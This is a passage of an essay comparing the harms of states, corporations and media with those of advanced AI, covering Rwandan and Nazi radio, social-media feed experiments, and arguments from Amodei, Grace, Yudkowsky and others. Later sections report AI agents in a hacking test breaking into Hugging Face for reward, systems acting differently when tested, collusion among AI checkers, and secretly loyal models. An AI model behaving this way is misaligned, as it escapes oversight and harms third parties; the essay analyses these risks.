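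Critics doubt the size of the increase. The main estimates use an accounting category called the cost of goods sold, which omits much of what companies spend on marketing, management and software. James Traina (2018) added these expenses and found that most of the rise disappeared. In the example above, a firm that spent 17 cents less on factory workers and 17 cents more on programmers would seem to have raised its markup from 21% to 60%, even if its total costs and prices stayed the same. De Loecker and his colleagues reply that much of this spending is a fixed cost, which marginal cost should leave out. Steve Bond and colleagues (2021) made the more basic objection that company accounts usually record revenue instead of the number of units sold, and that if economists estimate *θ* from revenue, the formula no longer contains information about the markup.

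If the high estimates are right, customers have lost a good deal of money, and workers may have lost wages too. This is the ordinary record of private companies without armies, and the harm is far smaller than in Bengal. The companies with the greatest reach don't necessarily have the highest markups. A supermarket chain may serve most of a country's households and earn only a few cents on the dollar, because its customers can shop across the road. In 2015, Turing Pharmaceuticals raised the price of Daraprim, a drug for a parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a pill. The company had very little reach, since only a few thousand Americans a year needed the drug, but those patients had no other supplier. The chance to go elsewhere protects customers, which is one reason competition law doesn't look at size alone.

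### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a campaign that killed at least half a million members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. A popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence the station caused.

He relied on the fact that Rwanda's hills could block RTLM's signal to one village while a neighbouring village heard the station clearly. Comparing listeners with non-listeners could have been misleading, because people who hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in. RTLM broadcast from a mountain in the north-west and from the capital. He used transmitter data and detailed maps to predict reception in 1,065 villages, then compared villages within the same small district, adjusting for their altitude and distance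 from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for taking part in militia attacks and 432,000 for violence as individuals.

Full RTLM coverage raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62% to 69% compared with no coverage. Militia violence also rose in places within ten kilometres of villages that could hear the station, probably because local leaders who listened went out to recruit their neighbours. Overall, an estimated 51,000 perpetrators, or about 10% of the total, took part because of RTLM. They include about 22,000 militia members, more than a quarter of all those in the militias. Militias probably did most of the killing, so RTLM's share of the deaths could be higher than 10%.

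Prosecutions are an imperfect measure and may understate the broadcasts' effect, because more killing would have left fewer witnesses. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey and found that more of the respondents' children had died in places with better reception.

Radio Rwanda, the government-owned station, is the most useful comparison. It had eight transmitters to RTLM's two. It carried some hostile material, but it was much less extreme than RTLM and people trusted it less. Its coverage had no significant effect on violence. Even among listeners with the same radios and similar terrain, the outcome depended on who wrote the scripts.

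RTLM's influence also depended on conditions in Rwanda. Its backers belonged to the movement that seized the government in April 1994, so listeners had good reason to believe its promise that nobody would punish the killers. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* reports political scientist Scott Straus's objection that such broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. The statistical comparison can't rule this out, because every village in it was living through the same genocide. An identical station in a peaceful country where police arrested murderers might have caused little violence.

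### German radio under two governments

Researchers can compare two stations in Rwanda and, in Germany, one network under the control of two different groups. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studied what happened as the content of the broadcasts changed.

Before 1929, German stations mostly carried non-political programmes such as music, lectures and weather. The democratic government then introduced political news that favoured its own side, and gave no airtime to the Nazis or the Communists. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations, which broadcast Nazi propaganda for the five weeks before the March election. Adena and colleagues estimated signal strength in each locality and compared how the vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

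| Election | Who controlled radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The democratic government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Hitler's government | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio reduced the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points while their opponents controlled broadcasting, and raised it by about three once the Nazis were in control. The later effect is roughly a quarter of the party's gain between the elections of November 1932 and March 1933. Radio wasn't the main reason for that gain, since the Nazis were also attacking their opponents' meetings, closing newspapers and arresting Communist leaders.

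Even after the Nazis had consolidated their rule and monopolized the airwaves, the effect of their radio propaganda also depended on the audience. It increased denunciations and deportations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50. In places with no such history, it seems to have backfired and reduced deportations.

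This is the clearest evidence that control can matter more than reach, but it also gives some support to people who fear concentrated reach. The democrats who kept extremists off the air were trying to protect the republic, and for a while they succeeded. But because the government controlled the whole network, Hitler needed only one appointment to take it over. Locke's warning about good rulers and their successors applies here. If dozens of independent owners had run the stations, Hitler would have had to buy, frighten or close them one at a time, and five weeks might not have been enough.

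### Social media feeds

Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in the second half of 2020, more people than Goebbels could have reached. Many people blamed its software for dividing the country. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics test this during that year's presidential election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains that Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings.

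A common complaint was that people saw too many posts from those who already agreed with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, examined this in an experiment with 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For three months, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. They also saw fewer uncivil posts and less from sources that repeatedly spread false claims. But the change had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

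Reformers had also suggested showing posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested this for three months on Facebook and Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

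Part of the explanation may be that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, and other posts, such as family photographs, are unlikely to change anyone's vote. The participants had also heard about both candidates for months from many other sources, whereas RTLM's listeners had hardly any other news.

The effects could be larger than the experiments found. The experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they couldn't measure what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed and people then influenced one another, as the militias did in Rwanda. Facebook was also using temporary measures against false claims of voter fraud during part of the study, so the control group may have seen a tamer feed than usual.

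For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) worked without the company's help and paid 4,965 American users of X to keep a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. Users who switched the algorithm off didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

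This means that the algorithm could have influenced Meta's users years before anybody turned it off. Nyhan and colleagues could also rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. A shift that small could still decide a close election, as in Lazar's example. The safest conclusion is that changing a feed for a few months has modest effects on attitudes in a country with many other sources of news. That is poor support for the claim that reaching 231 million people is dangerous by itself, although it doesn't rule out that a platform's owner could do harm by trying.

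### Which institutions people study

Historians and social scientists choose their subjects partly because something terrible happened. Hundreds of radio stations have broadcast crop prices and dance music to poor villages, and no one has measured their effect on murders. RTLM is far better known than the radio soap opera that promoted reconciliation in Rwanda after the genocide. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) tested the soap opera and found that it did little to change listeners' private beliefs, but it changed what they thought their neighbours considered acceptable and made them more willing to voice dissent and to cooperate.

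The bias can also make the powerful look better than they are. Powerful people can hide what they have done. Before King Leopold II of Belgium handed over the Congo in 1908, his officials spent days burning its archives. British ministers concealed the aims of their bombing policy from Parliament. Harms that build up slowly are also easy to miss, as Sen and Drèze found with malnutrition in India. So the record probably overstates how often powerful institutions cause spectacular disasters and may understate how often they do slow or hidden damage.

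A fair test would list institutions by their reach before looking at what they did. Nobody has done this across states, companies and media together, but Harff came close for one kind of harm in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003). She studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997, comparing the 35 that led to genocide or political mass murder with the 91 that didn't. The factors that raised the risk included autocratic government, an ideology that excluded some group, and an earlier genocide in the same country. Six factors together separated the two groups with 74% accuracy for cases in the 1990s. The size of the state's administration wasn't one of the six, and the danger arose where governments were already losing control.

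That result fits the comparisons in which reach stayed about the same. India's sterilisation campaign grew when the government suspended checks and shrank when voters restored them, and German radio worked against the Nazis until Hitler controlled it. These are single cases, and checks, wealth and peace have occurred together for most of history, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. The cases still make it hard to believe that reach is the main cause of harm. Reach does determine how many people suffer when control fails. The Khmer Rouge could not have killed as many people as Mao did even if they had killed every Cambodian.

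## Advanced AI as an actor, compared with states and corporations

The militiamen in Rwanda, the tax collectors in Bengal and the announcers on German radio served institutions that could have done nothing without them. An advanced AI system might hold power without any staff. Under Lazar's test, it could do so provided that nobody effectively controls it. States and corporations are the closest precedents we have for such an actor, but they are a good guide only if the AI system would share the features that made them harmful or kept them in check.

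### Amodei's country of geniuses

In January 2026, Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as Anthropic's warning to the world. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a new country appears. It has 50 million inhabitants, about as many as South Korea, and each is much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. They also think ten times as fast as people elsewhere.

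Amodei lists five things the adviser should worry about. The country of AI systems may be hostile and able to dominate the world. If the systems follow instructions, terrorists could use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or company that controls them could use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country could be so productive that it causes mass unemployment abroad, and its inventions could change the world so fast that societies become unstable. He expects a competent official would call the country "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever". AI systems act on aims of their own only in the first of these worries. The other four concern what people do with AI or how economies and societies respond to it.

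Amodei's story is alarming because the country is clearly powerful and its motives are unknown. The adviser needs to know about both to judge the threat. Canada has long lived next to a country that could conquer it, but for most of the past century its governments had more pressing worries. Many Canadians became alarmed in early 2025, when President Trump talked about making Canada the fifty-first state. American military strength had hardly changed since the year before, so they were reacting to new evidence about intentions. The same remark from the prime minister of Iceland would not have alarmed them, because Iceland could not conquer Canada.

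Speed would make a dangerous country harder to deal with, but it wouldn't make a friendly one hostile. If the geniuses thought at ordinary speed, the adviser would have time to study them, find allies and correct early mistakes. Many of President Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, but the group used the crisis's thirteen days to move towards a naval blockade. An opponent thinking ten times as fast could have fitted 130 days of thinking into the same period.

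The story also makes the adviser unusually ignorant. A country that suddenly materialises has no record of wars, treaties or trade, while developers build AI systems in stages and can test them. Amodei answers that training an AI system is more like growing something than building it, and that systems can behave differently in tests than in use. If he is right, the adviser's ignorance is realistic. But his claim is about AI in particular, and we couldn't have inferred it from the country's power.

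Amodei doesn't infer danger from power alone either. He thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but that the key question is whether it would. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, partly because it assumes that AI systems single-mindedly pursue one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that they pick up a wide range of humanlike motives. He prefers a more modest claim, that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability together are a recipe for existential danger, even without a specific account of how the harm would happen. This is close to the argument from institutions, but it requires much more than power. Amodei has a commercial interest in persuading people that systems like his company's will be extremely powerful, although it is less obvious that he gains by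 calling them dangerous.

### Grace's objection about corporations

If great power and doubtful motives were enough to make catastrophe likely, large companies should probably have caused one by now. Katja Grace (2022) develops this objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by substituting corporations for AI systems in the usual argument for an AI catastrophe. In brief, the two versions are as follows.

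| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They will pursue goals | Systems that pursue goals are useful, so developers will build them | Companies that pursue goals make money, so investors will fund them |
| The goals will be bad | Nobody knows how to give a system exactly human values, and most other goals conflict with them | Nobody knows how to give a company exactly human values, and revenue is a poor substitute |
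| They could take control | Systems far more capable than people could take the future out of human hands | Companies can do far more than any one person, so they could too |

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion about corporations. Grace grants that the argument points to real problems with them, but people and other organisations have kept those problems more or less under control. She concludes that the argument about AI proves too much as it stands. Someone may reply that corporations are safer because they are made of people, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. But then the original argument has to include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

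Her objection counts against the claim that catastrophe is probable. It counts much less against the five-step argument. That argument's general premise already implies that large corporations are dangerous by default, and its conclusion is only that precautions are justified. Most people accept that conclusion about corporations. Countries require companies to publish audited accounts, make them pay for the harm they cause and forbid some mergers. But on its own, the comparison with corporations would support precautions of roughly this strength for AI, and nothing as drastic as a ban.

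Grace also chose corporations, the mildest kind of powerful institution. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. The reply suggests that some companies would keep nuclear weapons too if governments let them. This is speculation, but the East India Company did keep a large army when allowed to. Once we include governments, the record of powerful organisations is much less clearly reassuring, and the reply concludes only that it might support either side.

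Grace's demand for a relevant difference is still fair. Anyone who proposes one must identify a feature that helps explain why corporations haven't destroyed us and that AI lacks.

### Whether corporations are already superintelligent

Some people deny that advanced AI differs importantly in ability from states and corporations. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl says that superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because they can all do things that people can't do alone. On this view, artificial superintelligence would extend existing human relationships.

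The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a group that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, as people think better than chimpanzees. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves even that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups.

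Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity, uses examples in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* to show that a group's advantage over its best member depends on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large public team that voted on its moves. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their own chief executives.

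Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepts more of the comparison. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he responds to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that Silicon Valley's fear of ruthless machines really reflects its own capitalism. Alexander agrees that companies and future superintelligences both pursue goals without caring about everything people value. For example, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy real friendships, but the company has little incentive to act on this. He denies, however, that this similarity makes them the same thing or counts against the danger from AI. A fusion power plant would work like a star, but that doesn't mean that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any.

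Alexander and Yudkowsky are right that calling a corporation superintelligent doesn't make it a good model for AI. It is harder to show that intelligence explains the difference in danger between the two. Grace notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems may lack them. These examples offer limited reassurance, because a brilliant person has one body and needs sleep, whereas Amodei expects that the computers used to train an advanced system could run millions of copies of it. Low intelligence may explain why companies haven't taken over the world, but it hasn't stopped them from doing great harm, such as the East India Company's ruin of Bengal.

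### Staff who can refuse

Yudkowsky also points out that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people who would object to some things, such as their own deaths. His standard example of a misaligned superintelligence is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn everything else, including us, into them. He can imagine, with difficulty, a board of directors manoeuvring itself into a decision like that, but companies seldom act against the interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders.

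People sometimes refuse orders at decisive moments. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. But an institution's members protect outsiders much less well than they protect themselves, because people often go along with orders that harm someone else. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion whose commander told about 500 men in July 1942 that they were going to shoot the Jews of a Polish town. He offered to excuse those who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward at once.

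This may be enough to explain why no corporation has tried to kill everyone, since its own staff would die too. But corporations often do a great deal of harm to strangers, so this explanation answers Grace only on extinction, not on lesser disasters.

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes fully automated companies that trade with one another whether or not anybody else wants what they produce. A mine could sell iron to a robot factory that sold its robots back to the mine, and both could keep growing. Alexander admitted that he had probably taken the idea too far, but the story is an early version of what later writers call gradual disempowerment. The companies in it keep their goals and lose only their employees, who today might ask what the iron is for or stop coming to work.

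An AI system could be trained to refuse harmful orders, and companies already train systems to refuse some. But a million copies of one system wouldn't judge orders independently of each other. If the training left a gap, each copy would probably have it, so a harmful order that got past one would get past most of the others.

### Thinking at human speed

A company can hire more people, but it can't make them think faster. Yudkowsky notes that speed is the one thing that doesn't increase when more people work in parallel. Judges, journalists and competitors think at the same speed as the company's managers, so they have a chance to respond before the company completes its plans.

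Companies have already lost this protection in automated trading. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes, while the staff tried to work out what was wrong. The software acted faster than the people responsible for it could understand, even though it wasn't intelligent and had no aims.

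Speed matters less when plans depend on the physical world. A system that designed a new drug in an afternoon would still have to wait months to see whether patients recovered, and a factory would still take time to build. Amodei includes this limit in his definition of powerful AI. Grace adds that AI may speed up AI research without causing an explosion, because technology has long helped to improve technology and the process can be slow. So the difference in speed should worry people most where computers carry out actions as well as plan them, as in finance and computer security. In other areas, an AI system could out-plan its overseers, but they might still have time to notice what it was building.

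This difference in speed passes both of Grace's tests better than the others, since human slowness helps other people restrain companies and AI lacks it. It also supports the older worry about uncorrected mistakes without assuming anything about motives. If regulators take two years to respond to a misbehaving company, its managers have two years to prepare for the decision, while an AI system would have the equivalent of twenty years at Amodei's ratio.

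### Goals that no member holds

Companies may be less dangerous than Grace's argument suggests because they don't pursue their goals consistently. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because she fears prison, or let a rival win because she wants to retire. A perfectly coherent agent would rank every possible outcome and always choose the action it expected to lead to the best ones. Yudkowsky says corporations don't meet the conditions for this, and neither do the people in them.

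But AI systems may not meet them either. Grace thinks many useful systems will behave like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable but doesn't look for strange new ways to do it. She also doubts that an incoherent system would necessarily make itself coherent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict and decides that oranges are only as good as pears, its preferences are still circular. Amodei likewise reports that current systems have a mixture of motives, although he expects them to become more coherent as they take on longer tasks. Coherence is therefore a doubtful way to distinguish AI from corporations, and incoherence isn't very safe anyway. The East India Company's employees in Bengal often ignored the shareholders' interests to enrich themselves, and this was a large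 part of the harm.

The philosopher Christian List finds a deeper similarity in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where he argues that organised groups and some AI systems are both non-human agents that form something like beliefs and goals and act on them. His earlier work with Philip Pettit shows how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors must decide whether a chemical plant is safe, and it is safe only if the valves are sound and the operators are trained.

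| | Are the valves sound? | Are the operators trained? | Is the plant safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on every question, it contradicts itself. To avoid this, it might vote only on the valves and the operators, and infer from those votes whether the plant is safe. It would then declare the plant safe, although two of its three directors think it isn't. So we can't always tell what a company will do from the kind of people who work there, just as we can't tell what an AI system will do from its engineers.

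List argues that AI systems, like companies, could in principle bear responsibility for what they do. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can act as moral agents, or if somebody else has agreed to take on the liability. He doesn't think moral agency requires consciousness, which he doubts companies have.

The comparison helps explain how a non-human actor can have aims, but it is less useful for explaining how to restrain one. Fines work on a company because its shareholders lose money, and the threat of prison works because its directors want to avoid it. A court may be unable to take away anything an AI system would mind losing. Making the system's owner liable restores the incentive, at least while the owner can still control the system and afford the damages, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a hundred million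 people.

### Rivals of equal strength

Companies have to deal with other companies, governments, trading partners and public opinion. Yudkowsky thinks this is a major reason they behave as well as they do, and Bowkis thinks nothing else has worked so far. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said there were few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis replies that people already control nation states to some extent, although no individual could match one.

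Bowkis therefore hopes to use AI systems against each other. In a method called debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which one wins. If it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, each system does best by being honest. He admits that people may be unable to judge an argument between systems much cleverer than they are.

Balancing one power against another protects the weak only if the strong remain rivals. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another and fairly evenly matched, yet they agreed to divide Poland, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state. People who relied on several advanced AI systems to check each other could end up like Poland, particularly if the systems were copies that could easily cooperate. Madison's branches of government had to answer to voters, and their officials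 had personal reasons to resist each other. Somebody would have to create similar accountability and incentives for AI systems.

An advanced AI may also have no equals. Yudkowsky worries that if one project is two months ahead when its system starts to improve itself, the system could think so fast that two months becomes an enormous lead. If Grace is right about slow feedback, the followers could catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers what would happen if they didn't. International relations scholars say that states exist in anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them. A state with a decisive lead in AI could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, but if it lost control of the system, the system could be at the top instead.

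The paper also compares arguments about power-seeking AI with neorealism, the theory that states want power mainly because nobody else will guarantee their survival. It describes how people might fear that an AI system was about to gain power over them, while the system expected them to shut it down. As in Hobbes's argument about neighbours who can't trust each other, both could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

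Neorealism predicts that states will face pressure to seek power, but it allows for some to resist. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has survived without one. Grace makes a similar point about goals, writing that taking over the universe would help her to find romance but would be so difficult and take so many resources that she has never seriously considered it. An AI system might also lose less by trading with people than by fighting them. That depends largely on how much it would lose by fighting, and a system that no rival could punish would lose much less than Costa Rica would.

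### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published a technical report on the incident in August. METR had investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites both reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when pursuing reward, the score that developers use in training. Such a system need not be hostile to people or want to rule them. It may break into someone else's computers just because that looks like a way to score well.

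The incident bears most directly on the hope that AI systems can check one another. Anyone who plans to use one system to inspect another has to keep the two from colluding, and METR's investigation of the incident had to cover collaboration between agents. By Lazar's test, a system under somebody's effective control doesn't hold power, but OpenAI did not effectively control its agents while they were breaking into another company.

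The incident is much weaker evidence about the power to reshape society. In 2000, a computing student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected millions of computers worldwide, but nobody concluded that he had power comparable to a state's. A break-in gives someone access to particular machines, often only until the owner notices. The agents also depended on computers that people could turn off.

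These agents were also taking part in hacking tests, so their conduct is weak evidence of how often an agent that books flights would attack anybody. But a person testing the security of one system knows not to break into others, and usually doesn't.

### Whether a friendly AI would be our master

Making an AI system reliably kind would remove most of these worries, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks one would remain. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he applies Pettit's theory of domination to a superintelligence that cares about people and looks after them well. If it could still interfere in our choices at will, without regard for our interests, we would be like pets with a kind owner. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly wouldn't be enough, and that people who expect research to lead to superintelligence should reconsider whether to do it at all.

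Morgan Luck replies in *Freedom, AI, and God* (2025) that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad, comparing such an AI to God. Religious believers think that an all-powerful being could interfere in anything they do and that nobody could stop him. By Sparrow's reasoning, God dominates them, yet many regard living under God as a blessing. If domination by a perfectly good being is acceptable, then perhaps the trouble with ordinary masters is that they aren't good enough.

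The comparison is less helpful when we ask why the believer feels safe. Traditionally, believers hold that God is good by nature and couldn't become cruel. An AI system would be friendly because its training had gone well, but later training, an attacker or competition with less friendly systems could make it less friendly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a system that starts out aligned may not stay aligned. We would be relying on the system's continued goodwill, as Harriet Taylor relied on her husband's.

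Luck could still be right that some domination is worth accepting. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably choose to live as the pet of a machine that could cure it, and Sparrow needs to explain why that would be a mistake. But people may be able to get such benefits without being dominated. On Pettit's view, a state can tax its citizens without dominating them if they control it. An AI system that people could collectively correct or switch off would be more like that state than like a master, even if it were much cleverer than they are. Sparrow describes a system that is kind but that nobody can overrule. His argument gives people a reason to want control as well as kindness, without requiring them to predict that the system will ever do harm.

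### What carries over from institutions to AI

The dangers that carry over best from states and corporations to advanced AI are the ones that don't depend on human nature. An AI system can be wrong, and its mistakes will be worse if nobody can overrule it. It can have aims that none of its makers chose, just as a board can reach a conclusion that most of its directors reject. It can also get into a conflict with people because each side fears what the other will do.

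Acton's warning that power corrupts depends on human motives, but it still has some relevance to AI. Amodei points out that AI systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that rebel, and could pick up a power-hungry personality from it. Such a system might then behave like a corrupt official because it had learned to imitate one. Whether this happens depends on the training, so we can't judge how likely it is from the history of kings.

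Advanced AI lacks many of the constraints that limit the harm institutions do. Governments and companies need large numbers of people to cooperate, and those people think slowly, talk to journalists, sometimes refuse, and eventually grow old and die. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners from the camps within weeks of his death in 1953. An AI system wouldn't die of natural causes, and its owner or the system itself could copy it. Rivals and legal liability could restrain AI as they restrain companies, but only if people put these checks in place and they work on a system that the threat of prison doesn't deter.

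Developers can also test and change an AI system in ways that are impossible with a ministry. They can run the same system through a thousand simulated crises before giving it any authority, and if they dislike the result, they can modify it or restore an earlier version. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that this access to a system's internals makes it easier to align than a person. Bowkis replies that even a small failure rate would be serious when a single failure could be catastrophic, and the tests are less useful if systems can detect testing. Still, if developers could test a system reliably and keep the ability to stop it, they would have more control over it than most citizens have over their government.

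The good record of companies and democratic states is therefore weak evidence that an AI actor would be safe, because those institutions operate under many restraints that AI may lack. But we can't treat the crimes of unchecked governments as a forecast for AI, since those governments had human rulers with human motives. To show that an AI system is dangerous in the way an unaccountable government is, someone has to show that it would escape effective control. Whether it would depends on how its developers build, test and supervise it.

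## Advanced AI as a tool and as a general technology

If developers could reliably control an AI system, it would follow somebody's instructions, and that person might be a dictator. The system could therefore be dangerous without having goals of its own. AI might also spread through the economy as electricity did, with millions of people using it for their own purposes and nobody directing the overall effect. We can consider both cases without asking what goals AI systems will have.

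### Rulers who need fewer people

Around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. His subjects supply everything else he uses against them, including soldiers and informers, so he would fall if enough of them stopped helping.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this dependence. In their view, states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Rulers and employers also need people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more than it seems to, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For a government, the argument runs roughly as follows:

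1. A government needs taxes, soldiers and officials, and it gets them from people who can refuse to work, fight or obey.
2. AI systems take over more and more of this work, and taxes on the companies that own them replace taxes on wages.
3. Refusal then costs the government little, so strikes, mutinies and uprisings lose their force.
4. The government has less to gain from schools and hospitals, and less to lose by taking away rights.
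5. If it does take rights away, people have no leverage left to win them back.

Nobody has to plan this. A ministry may automate its tax office to save money, and an army may buy autonomous weapons because its rivals have them.

Companies could also need fewer workers. According to *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Employers that large have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable. Customers could lose influence too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and consumers have money mainly because they work. If wages collapsed, companies would produce for whoever still had money to spend.

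The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. But pensioners are already in much the same position. Most do no paid work and couldn't fight, yet governments in rich democracies treat them well, largely because they vote. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. The evidence is limited, though, because the workers and soldiers around pensioners are their children and expect to grow old themselves.

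Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and ignore everyone else. The statistical evidence is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the order of events may matter. A country with strong elections when AI arrives might keep them.

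Oil money frees a government from depending on taxes, but not from depending on workers and soldiers. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1978, but he needed workers to pump the oil, and their strikes cut output by more than half. In February 1979 his generals declared the army neutral, and his government fell. An AI system that could run the oilfields and guard the palace would have removed his dependence on both groups.

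However, the need for willing people has never been a very reliable check on rulers. Stalin's government needed peasants to grow its grain, but in 1932 and 1933 it took so much of it that millions starved. Dependence gives a ruler a reason to keep most people alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well.

It is also unclear how soon AI could replace whole organisations. In May 2026, Google reported that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, published a critique noting that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that simple operating systems are a common student project, so the agents might have copied existing code. The critique still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little help.

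### Seizing power without accomplices

A ruler might use AI to stay in power. 80,000 Hours also worries that a small group could use AI to take power. Plotters normally have to recruit people who may betray them. In July 2016, an officer told Turkey's intelligence service about a planned coup, and the plotters had to start hours early. A group that commanded enough military AI systems would need to recruit fewer people.

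80,000 Hours describes three ways to get such command. An army might train its systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer might give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but serve the developer when it matters. Later systems might inherit that loyalty. Or a group with a big lead in hacking might take over other people's systems.

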